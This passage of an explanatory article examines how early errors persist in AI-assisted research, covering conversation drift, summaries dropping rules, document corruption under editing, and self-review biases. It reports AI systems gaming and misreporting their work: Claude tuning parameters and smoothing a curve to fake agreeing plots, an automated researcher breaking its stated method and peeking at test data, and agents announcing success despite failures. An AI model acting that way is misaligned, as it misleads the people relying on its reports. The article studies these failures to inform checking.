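Even if a model's mistakes are unrelated, a model that errs on 1% of steps will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But in the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, mistakes already in the history made new ones more likely. If a single mistake raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, the next 100 steps would contain at least five mistakes on average instead of one.

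Models that reason at length before answering mostly avoided this effect in the running-total test, but they did no better than other models when Laban and colleagues split up the instructions. This may be because a model can correct a wrong total by adding up the numbers again, while an unstated assumption is harder to spot. Reasoning models may also make more assumptions. The two that Laban and colleagues tested wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with the user's requirements.

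### Very long contexts

Length is a separate problem. The conversations in Laban and colleagues' study went wrong long before the context was full, since nearly all of them fitted into 8,000 tokens and none needed more than 20,000. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

Newer models handle long inputs better, though unevenly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog survey from March, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that stayed highly reliable at a million tokens, and that Gemini and GPT models got noticeably worse. Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* had models find a figure in a long text and check a claim against it. In results updated in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was right 92% of the time, GPT-5.5 88% and Qwen 3.6 Plus 59%. These are averages, so they don't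 show how quickly accuracy falls with length.

Finding a figure is also easier than noticing that an old assumption no longer holds. A model may have a correction in its context and still give it too little weight, especially if the correction came in the middle of the conversation. In Laban and colleagues' summarising task, the user supplied new documents with each message. After the eighth message, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from that message, but only 8% were to documents from the second or third. The pattern was weaker in more capable models.

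### A user who notices and objects

The simulated user in these experiments never says that an answer is wrong, except in the setting with a final correction. It just supplies another piece of the instruction. Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations go wrong more often than their simulations, because real users can be unclear, change their minds or never supply all the information. But real users can also stop a mistake early, so the simulations could overstate the problem for people who read each answer critically.

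Chen and colleagues tested a more active user, which began with an arithmetic problem containing wrong numbers and then corrected them one at a time. The four small models solved between 59% and 81% of these problems. Each scored 3 to 12 percentage points higher than when the user only added missing facts. The researchers' special training raised the range to between 64% and 90%. Explicit corrections therefore seem to help, but they don't always undo the earlier work, at least in small models.

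A correction such as "the price is 50, not 40" specifies what the model should change. People who doubt a theory often can't be so precise. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up, and the library volunteer asked for weaknesses in general. Neither of them identified the step that was wrong. None of these experiments tests how well a model responds to a vague doubt about work it has been developing for hours.

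The experiments also assume that the user ends up with the facts right, so a model can recover by going back to what the user said. In the library inquiry, the user proposed the faulty definition and the model adopted it. Removing the model's replies would have left the definition in place, and starting a new conversation with a list of everything the user had said would have carried it over.

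## How research and writing workflows carry an early error forward

Starting a new conversation removes the model's old replies, but most projects also carry results between sessions in documents. The user saves a list of papers, then a table of results, then a draft, and gives each to the model as the starting point for the next stage. An error in one of these documents reaches the next stage without the doubts people had about it when it was first written down.

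### What each stage leaves behind

Suppose the library volunteer had run the project in stages, each in its own session, instead of in ten exchanges.

| Handover | What the next stage receives | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Question to literature search | A request for papers on "the rebound effect" | The effect was a hunch, and the volunteer chose one definition out of several |
| Literature search to analysis | Eight papers on how institutions recover from a shock | How each paper measured recovery |
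| Analysis to draft | "All 60 libraries rebounded" | No possible result could have counted against the hunch |
| Draft to summary | "Visits rebound after a slump because of loyal visitors" | The word "perhaps" before the explanation |
| Summary to next session | "Established: rebound effect. Next: write the funding proposal" | The spreadsheet, the draft and the definition |

Each handover looks like reasonable tidying, but by the last one, a model could check the effect only by requesting a spreadsheet and a definition that nobody had mentioned.

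The literature search can also make a private definition look like an accepted one. A paper on museums after a flood might use "rebound" to mean a return to normal attendance, which a museum can fail to achieve, whereas no library can fail the volunteer's test for a rebound. A list of eight papers that use the same word still makes it seem that other researchers have already observed the effect.

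### How a guess becomes a stated fact

Language models often remove doubt when they rewrite a text, even when asked only to paraphrase it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A small model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

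The researchers had five models paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings and also rewrite them as news. Another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the sentences, depending on the model. Across both tasks, four of the five models made 50 to 75% of the tentative sentences sound more certain, but only 20 to 50% of the confident ones less certain.

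The imbalance was larger when the models worked on whole abstracts from 500 academic papers, where increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. Belem and colleagues have not yet checked their measure against human judgment as thoroughly for longer texts. People also disagree a good deal about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the overall shift toward certainty is more reliable than any single comparison.

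Repeated rewriting raised certainty further in medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite, so one rewrite may remove most of the caution a draft would lose over several. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still differed in certainty from the original.

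A reader may have little reason to suspect that an early error has been carried forward. In the experiments in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found text more polished and credible after it had passed through a chain of AI systems, even though its factual content had deteriorated.

### What automatic summaries drop

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested what survives when software replaces a long session's history with a summary. They asked models to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or around the original program. The rules appeared only in the first message, and the instructions for writing each summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

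On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.9, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule stays lost unless somebody restates it. The losses varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7.

The programs worked about equally well whether the software summarised early and often or late and rarely, so a user who looked only at the results would not have noticed that the rules had been lost. Losing the rules does not seem to have caused the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

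Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries dropped 19% of these instructions, or 24.5% according to a second judging model. The summaries lost 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A model can often work out what it is building from the files it has made, but a user's remark that a definition is provisional may exist only in the conversation.

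The loss is also hard to notice afterwards because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect an error in a summary from the summary alone. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries also become less stable in length and content as sessions grow, which makes it hard to predict what they will leave out.

### Documents under repeated editing

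A document can deteriorate even when the user never asks for a summary. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out and return the original document. In one pair, a model split an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merged the files back into one ledger in date order. They used real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and crystallography, and ran ten pairs of edits in a row.

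After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 81%, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. All three had scored above 94% after the first two edits, so a user who checked the early work carefully would have had reason to trust the model with the rest. Performance also varied by field. Seventeen of the 19 models tested could edit Python code with almost no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

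Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting the rows in a ledger may reveal that one is missing, but it won't reveal a wrong amount.

Each of these edits reorganised a whole document, so a smaller change, such as correcting a few commas, would probably do less damage. The models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

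Revising an essay raises a different problem, because the writer wants it to change. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions of the same essays by people and by GPT-5 mini. The model's revisions moved the essays further from the originals than people's revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits. The comparison used numerical representations of meaning, which may also respond to style. Still, an author who asks for several light polishes may end up defending an argument that is no longer quite their own.

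### The arithmetic of a long project

Small chances of error add up quickly. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a serious error. If the steps are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 50 succeed is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose that a check after each step catches half of the errors, and that the user fixes them. The chance that a step leaves an error behind falls to 1%, and the chance of a clean project rises to 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. More generally, if p is the chance of an error at each step, c the share that checking catches and n the number of steps, the chance that no error remains is

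(1 − p × (1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of errors caught | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| Half | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| Nine tenths | 98% | 90% | 82% |

A single check at the end of a project gives the same result as a check after every step if it catches the same share of errors, but correcting those errors takes far more work. If the final check finds an error in step 2 of a 50-step project, the 48 steps that followed may need to be redone.

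In real work, errors tend to cluster in difficult material rather than occur independently at each step, as the editing experiments show. Laban and colleagues counted the runs with at least one large failure, meaning a pair of edits that lowered the document's score by ten points or more. These failures caused about 80% of all the damage, but they affected many fewer runs than they would have if every pair of edits had carried the same independent risk as the first pair.

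| Model | Runs with a large failure after 2 edits | Expected after 20 if independent | Observed after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55% |

Some documents probably went wrong repeatedly while others stayed intact, and errors would be similarly uneven across research projects. Suppose half of all projects were on familiar topics, with a 0.5% chance of error per step, and half were on unfamiliar topics, with a 3.5% chance. The average would still be 2%, but about 47% of 50-step projects would succeed, compared with 36% if every project had a 2% chance of error per step. The success rate would be 78% for familiar topics and only 17% for unfamiliar ones. A user working on a new theory is more likely to be in the unfamiliar group.

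An early error can also make later ones more likely, as it did in the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues. But some errors make a program crash or two totals disagree, so the user goes back without any planned check. The figure of 36% could therefore be too high or too low for a particular project.

Independence matters even more for the checks. Two checks that each catch half of the errors will together catch three quarters if they are independent, which raises the chance of an error-free 50-step project to 78%. If the second check misses everything the first one missed, the chance stays at 61%. Asking the same model again is often closer to the second case. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised answers up to five times, and any improvement came almost entirely from the first revision. This was also true when the starting answer came from a different model.

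A check that catches half of the errors may also miss the ones that matter most. In the library project, a model could find every arithmetic mistake and broken chart label, which might be most of the errors, but fail to flag the faulty definition each time. The volunteer could then repeat the check any number of times without catching that error.

### A wrong formula in a physics paper

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, tried to produce a research paper by giving Claude Opus 4.5 only written instructions. The paper was about the debris from electron-positron collisions and a point in the data where the usual approximations stop working. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. His account is on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

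By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. For one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty because the effect looked too large, then smoothed the curve.

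Claude revised the draft under Schwartz's supervision, but the most serious error remained. The paper's central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later calculation depended on it. Schwartz did not spot the error right away either, because the formula looked natural. The error lasted from the start of the work through a complete draft and a revision, and only a specialist's reading exposed it.

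Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences which part to derive again, and Claude derived it correctly. Claude could have done this earlier, but it had treated the formula as settled.

Claude's own checks were of little use here. When Schwartz asked it to verify some formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. He had more success asking GPT and Gemini to check detailed versions of the calculations, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But in several places he found that all three models had missed the same terms, so their agreement could not be treated as three independent checks.

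The correct final plot looks similar to an earlier one that Claude had largely faked, and nobody could have told from the plots alone which was right. The project still succeeded. It took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI.

### An automated researcher that twice presented invalid work

Schwartz read the equations himself, but Christopher Meiklejohn relied on reports, as he describes in *The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026). Meiklejohn, who has a PhD in computer systems, wanted a program that could recognise which song the band Goose was playing during a live show. He gave recordings, rules and a goal to a system built from language models. It chose the experiments, wrote and ran the code, interpreted the results and decided what to do next without asking him to approve each step.

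The system's first long run of work, which Meiklejohn calls a notebook, began with a test of whether two recordings were of the same song. He had told it to keep the training data separate from the test data, and its report showed a clean split. But it had split the data by pair rather than by recording, so the same recording could appear in one pair during training and in another during testing. The program could therefore score well by recognising recordings from its training data.

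The next, harder question in the notebook was how to detect when the band was improvising. When the system had no record of where the improvisation began and ended, it counted the first and last 90 seconds of a track as composed and everything between as improvised. Meiklejohn described the resulting detector on a public web page and showed it to two friends. An audit on 44 recordings not used to set the detector's thresholds then exposed the mistake. Of the 38 that were long enough to use, many had composed passages in the middle, and the detector repeatedly mistook changes within those passages for improvisation.

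He started a second notebook on 30 April 2026, with a written method that rejected the 90-second rule. The first program the system wrote used the rule anyway. The method also reserved 25 recordings of five songs for a final test, but the system opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its approach. Comparing the code with the method could have revealed both violations, but the workflow didn't include that check.

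Meiklejohn stopped the second notebook on 6 May. In that week the 90-second rule had spread into analyses, charts, two draft blog posts and listening exercises he had sent to friends. He had told the system on 4 May to delete everything from the first notebook, but the rule had already carried over into the new work.

Eleven days later, an inventory turned up 1,120 files from the two abandoned notebooks in a storage area outside the project folder. A later notebook had used 131 of them to calculate one of its thresholds. Removing those 131 files changed the threshold only slightly, but their use showed that deleting a conversation and its visible files may not be enough to start afresh.

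Meiklejohn knew why test data must stay separate, but he worked from the reports because, he explains, a researcher is not autonomous if a person has to reconstruct its every run. The reports were persuasive partly because they were complete. In *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026), he notes that code, prose, caveats and charts can now arrive together, so quickly that their agreement feels like evidence. The same process produced all of them, so they would have agreed whether or not the result was valid.

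### Four attempts at automated research

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a more formal version of the same experiment. Six AI agents divided the work of generating an idea, proposing hypotheses, planning experiments, evaluating the output, revising the plan and outlining a paper. They passed their work along in shared files, and the coding tool Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Of four machine learning ideas, one led to a published paper.

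| Idea | What went wrong | How far the error got | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI players that learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners | A model misread an earlier paper's suggestion for future work, and the coding model later wrote only a skeleton of the method | Through planning and two attempts at the code | The earlier paper's authors pointed out the misreading; comments in the code described the simplification |
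| Planning in an unpredictable environment | Training was too slow, so the coding model replaced the central method with a simpler one | To the evaluation of results | The evaluating agent compared the program with the original hypothesis |
| A system that learns from an image model's perceptions | The plan used a fixed set of data, but the method has to collect new data as it learns | To the evaluation of results | Problems in the experiment itself |
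| Detecting attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training | The experiment produced meaningless output that no agent flagged | To the evaluation of results | A person stepped in |

While working on the second idea, Claude Code dropped the planned tree search, a way of comparing possible sequences of actions, but the method kept a name that referred to it. A reader of the paper would have thought the researchers had tested the original idea. The test was also too easy, since both the new method and the one it was meant to beat avoided every catastrophe. The evaluating agent caught both problems, so automatic checks at a handover can work.

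Trehan and Chopra found that models repeatedly announced success despite clear failures. They traced this to the evaluating model reading reports that the coding model had written, instead of the raw records of each experiment. The reports emphasised whatever had gone well. Each stage started from the previous stage's interpretation, and the model that wrote the paper exaggerated further, with phrases such as "the first ever paper".

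The fourth idea became a paper about why the detection method fails. It passed a code audit and reviews by one person and three AI reviewers at a conference for research by AI systems, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Four ideas are too few to estimate how often such projects fail, and the 2025 models now have several successors.

### A year of AI-first economics

Joshua Gans, an economist, spent 2025 using AI to turn his list of unwritten ideas into papers as fast as possible. He did not discuss drafts with colleagues before submitting them, and left journals to judge them.

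Gans expected mathematical mistakes, so he checked the derivations carefully. He missed errors in the step before the mathematics. Some papers claimed to establish an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour, without fully working out what each person in the model knew or whether the type of equilibrium suited the problem. Gans had previously kept his models simple enough to check against intuition, but AI made it easy to produce more general models that he could not check this way.

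These errors lasted until the referees' reports came back. Gans says that at least one referee always noticed, though rarely more than one, and that he was able to repair each paper. But he could only count the errors that somebody found. Suppose three referees each have an independent 20% chance of spotting a flaw. At least one will spot it 49% of the time, and in most of those cases only one will. An author would see the pattern Gans describes, even though about half of the flaws would be published.

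Gans caught other errors before submitting to a journal, partly by using different models to check one another. He says he still lost many days to believing he had a result when he did not, because the models stated false results with confidence.

With AI, he also faced fewer of the difficult steps that used to make him ask whether a project was worth finishing. He had not thought of those steps as a filter, but with fewer of them he finished papers on waiting at airports and leaving theatres, and learned only from referees that the ideas were minor. He now leaves every paper alone for at least a month before releasing it.

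### False citations that survive review

Invented references are easier to count than errors in reasoning because it is possible to check whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references can't be matched, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

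Most of these invented references appear a few at a time in papers whose other references are real. This fits a workflow in which an author asks a model for sources, receives a mix of real and invented ones, and does not look them all up.

Moderation and publication remove only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints, papers released before peer review, that contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint server. The two figures come from different archives, but if both rates applied to the same invented reference, it would remain after both stages about two thirds of the time.

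Reviewers at leading conferences also miss some invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 of them in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The search covered only accepted papers, so it does not show how many false citations reviewers caught.

Fabricated references have also increased quickly in medicine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found them in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

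An invented reference can eventually seem real because, once a published paper cites it, Google Scholar may list the title as a work that others have cited. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. An author who looks up the title will find the entry and may cite the invented work again.

Invented citations are among the easiest errors to check, because databases of real papers exist. A real paper cited for something it does not show is harder to catch, because someone has to read it. No database lists bad definitions, so one like the library volunteer's could be more likely to survive review than an invented citation.

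### Checking becomes the slow step

Even simple errors, such as invented references, take work to confirm. The organisers of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, screened submissions for them in 2026. Their software wrongly flagged some real references, and Meiklejohn reports that at least three people reviewed every confirmed case.

Similarly, in Schwartz's project, Claude went through the seven stages of his plan in about two and a half hours of working time. But getting the results right took about a week, most of it spent on checks that Schwartz had to suggest.

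Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as a new bottleneck in science. The biggest question it raises for policymakers and science funders is how to check the many ideas that AI agents are expected to produce.

A backlog of untested ideas does no harm while everyone knows they are untested, but people may start using them before anyone has checked. If a research group can check two results a week and AI helps it produce ten, it will have about 400 unchecked results after a year and will have to choose which to check first. If it started with those that looked doubtful, it would probably leave the library paper until last, because all 60 libraries and all 45 museums agreed.

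## Whether a model can judge work from its own conversation

The easiest way to check a model's work is to ask the model, in the same conversation, whether the work contains any mistakes. The library volunteer tried this same-session review in exchange 7, and it missed the faulty definition. The common claim that models judge their own work too leniently covers three different effects.

| Effect | What happens | What researchers vary to measure it |
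|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A model ranks its own answers higher than other models rank them | Which model does the judging |
| Self-correction blind spot | A model corrects an error in the user's message but leaves the same error alone in its own reply | Where the error appears |
| Self-attribution bias | A model rates work more highly when the work is in its own part of the conversation | Where the work appears when the model rates it |

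Self-preference can persist in a new conversation because it depends on what the model treats as a good answer. The blind spot and self-attribution bias depend on where the text appears, so moving the text can reduce them.

### Models favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. All eight favoured their own work, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. For the smaller of two Qwen models, the difference was only 0.32 positions.

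Telling the judging models who had written each answer slightly weakened their preference for their own answers, so the preference does not seem to depend on knowing the author. A more likely cause is that a model writes and judges by the same standards. If it treats long, detailed answers as better, it will write them and then rank them highly. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a model was wrong to favour its own.

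Earlier studies probably exaggerated self-preference. They often had a model choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, and counted a vote for the wrong answer as bias. But a model that got the question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four such studies with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer. The judges often voted for that one too. That tendency accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

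Some self-preference remained. On a general knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave an average of 62% of its vote to its own wrong answers, 19 percentage points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias in judgments of code, even among texts that were highly predictable to the judge. The bias was stronger when the judge recognised its own work.

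Poor judgment could also explain part of the new medical result. A model that ranked answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5, which would look like favouritism if they deserved seventh place. This could apply to the Qwen models, whose answers came last. But random ranking can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top.

### Errors in a model's own reply

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures the blind spot by placing identical errors in two parts of a conversation. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins "The answer is 3". A model that corrects the user but not itself must be able to recognise the error.

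The main test covered 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The table shows how often they reached the right answer.

| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | School maths problems | Maths solutions with real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

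Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error moves into the model's reply:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's reply) / (success with the error in the user's message)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately from the 14 open models, recovered from 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but 42.7% of those in its own reply. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 1 − 42.7/99.7, or about 57%. The open models' blind spot averaged 64.5% across three sets of questions.

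Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could usually fix the mistake once something prompted them to recheck it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. Ordinary training examples mostly show polished answers and typically contain no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. Examples written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 of these examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

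The kind of training example seems to matter. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to correct them. The training did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. The models sometimes noticed one of their own errors and then repeated it.

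Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. A reasoning version of Llama 70B did slightly better on school maths when the error was in its own reply than when it was in the user's message. The 64.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to today's reasoning models, though a model that can reason may still have a blind spot when it answers without reasoning.

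These results are only indirect evidence about same-session review, because nobody in the experiment asked the model to check anything. Tsui also put "Wait" into the model's own reply, whereas a user who types "wait" sends a new message. Every example contained an error, so the test could not measure how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui planted most of the errors. For mistakes that small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, moving the text into the user's message led to a correction only 4.3 to 10.8% of the time. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of these mistakes that the models could have caught. The models may have been unable to catch the rest, wherever the text appeared.

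In the library example, the user introduced the faulty definition, and models in these tests were best at correcting errors in user messages. The blind spot therefore can't explain why the model accepted the definition in exchange 2. It may help explain why the mistake lasted, because the model's own replies relied on the definition from exchange 3 onwards.

### Rating code it has just written

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing same-session review, because models rated their own work. GPT-5 wrote fixes for problems in real software projects and rated how likely each was to be correct. The projects' tests then showed which fixes worked.

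The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| How GPT-5 saw its own fix | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
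| In its own previous reply | 0.92 |
| In the reply it was still writing | 0.89 |

The ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order with a score of 0.99, and about 11 in 100 with a score of 0.89. Most of the change came from higher ratings for fixes that failed, the ones a review is supposed to catch.

Self-preference can't explain this difference, because GPT-5 was judging GPT-5's code in all three rows. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's code, even when the researchers placed that code in Claude's part of the conversation. So scores seem to drop only when the model wrote the code and the code appears in its own part of the conversation. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so reasoning did not prevent the effect.

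Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues presented insecure code in a new conversation and changed only the stated author, a model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

The study covered only short conversations, not sessions with many exchanges or automatic summaries. The failing fixes were also easy to recognise in a new conversation, as the score of 0.99 shows, but a flawed definition in a new theory may be hard to recognise even there.

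### When an earlier answer stays in view

A model can also become more confident just because it sees what it said before. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing or hiding the first answer, and sometimes added advice supposedly from another model.

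Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information about the city.

The model did not always repeat the answer it could see. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong number. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced it, compared with 8.8% when they had not. So a visible answer makes a model less likely to reconsider, but the model can still reject an obvious mistake.

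Labels mattered more here than in the code experiment. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden. *Who Flips?* (2026) also found that seven models changed their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, when told that an argument against their answer was their own earlier output. Asking a model to treat its previous reply as someone else's work might therefore help with a short factual answer, but these experiments don't show whether it would help with a long document.

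When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice also lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. A user who says "I think this is wrong" may therefore get a retraction whether or not the work is wrong. The user would need to judge the retraction by the reason for it, such as a new calculation.

### Accepting a specific correction

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist good corrections to their own work and found no sign that they do. We would expect such resistance if models were generally defensive about their work.

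The researchers gave four models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas. They kept 85 drafts that broke a rule and found one small edit for each that fixed the problem without breaking another rule. The program confirmed both the error and the fix, so no model's opinion decided what counted as an improvement. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

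The models that wrote the originals rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point difference is the opposite of what defensiveness would produce, but it was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher). When the original writers rejected an edit, they nearly always cited a flaw in it, such as a spoiled rhyme scheme in a limerick. Only one of 39 rejections expressed a preference for the original. However, a model's stated reason may not be what determined its decision.

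In this comparison, the author and the new reviewer were always different models, and some models were stricter than others. Authors' rejection rates ranged only from 13.7% to 17.5%, while the new reviewers' ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. A lenient author paired with a strict reviewer would look open to correction even if it favoured its own draft. A larger sample would not fix this, but using the same model in both roles would have separated the effect of authorship from strictness. Guey and Bougault also say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

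They also chose mid-range models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the best models make too few mistakes on these tasks. Newer models could behave differently. Every edit was an improvement, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that recognises improvements from one that tends to agree with whatever the user proposes.

Even if the result holds, it does not contradict the findings on code ratings, because accepting a correction is easier than judging quality. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into noticing that there is an error, locating it and fixing it. A model given a ready-made edit only has to decide whether the edit helps, whereas a model rating a whole piece of work has to notice the error itself. A vague question about quality also leaves more room for the model's earlier work to influence its answer. Similarly, Claude failed to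 find the wrong formula in Schwartz's physics paper, but derived the correct one once he had said which part to redo.

### When same-session review can help

*Cross-Context Review* (2026), which tests review in a fresh session as a remedy, cites a 2024 survey that found no successful self-correction using only a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. The survey predates most current reasoning models, and the newer experiments give a better idea of which tasks are suitable.

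Same-session review is most likely to work when the model can redo a step from information already in the conversation. For example, it can add up a column again, check a draft against a list of requirements or test a program on a new input. The model should also do well when the user has found a problem and proposes a specific correction. Reasoning models are better placed to catch such slips. But stronger models may gain less from reviewing their own work than their ability suggests. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models fix a larger share of their own mistakes, as described in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), and proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct.

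A specific objection can be useful even from a poor reviewer, because the user can check whether it is right. General approval from the same session is much less useful. Suppose half of all drafts contain a serious mistake, and a reviewer approves every sound draft but also 60% of the flawed ones. Its approval raises the chance that a draft is sound from 50% to only about 63%. If the reviewer approved just 10% of the flawed drafts, the chance would rise to about 91%.

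In the library project, a specific question such as "Could any library fail this test?" might have worked where the volunteer's general request for weaknesses didn't. It would have directed the model to the faulty definition, and the model could have answered it by working through the wording. But the volunteer would have needed some doubt about the definition to think of that question.

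## Review in a fresh conversation: the method and its test results

In a fresh-context review, a user gives the finished document to a new session, without the earlier conversation that can make a model lenient towards its own work. The review covers the whole document, so the user doesn't have to suspect a particular step. Allan Brooks did something similar when he took his formula to Gemini.

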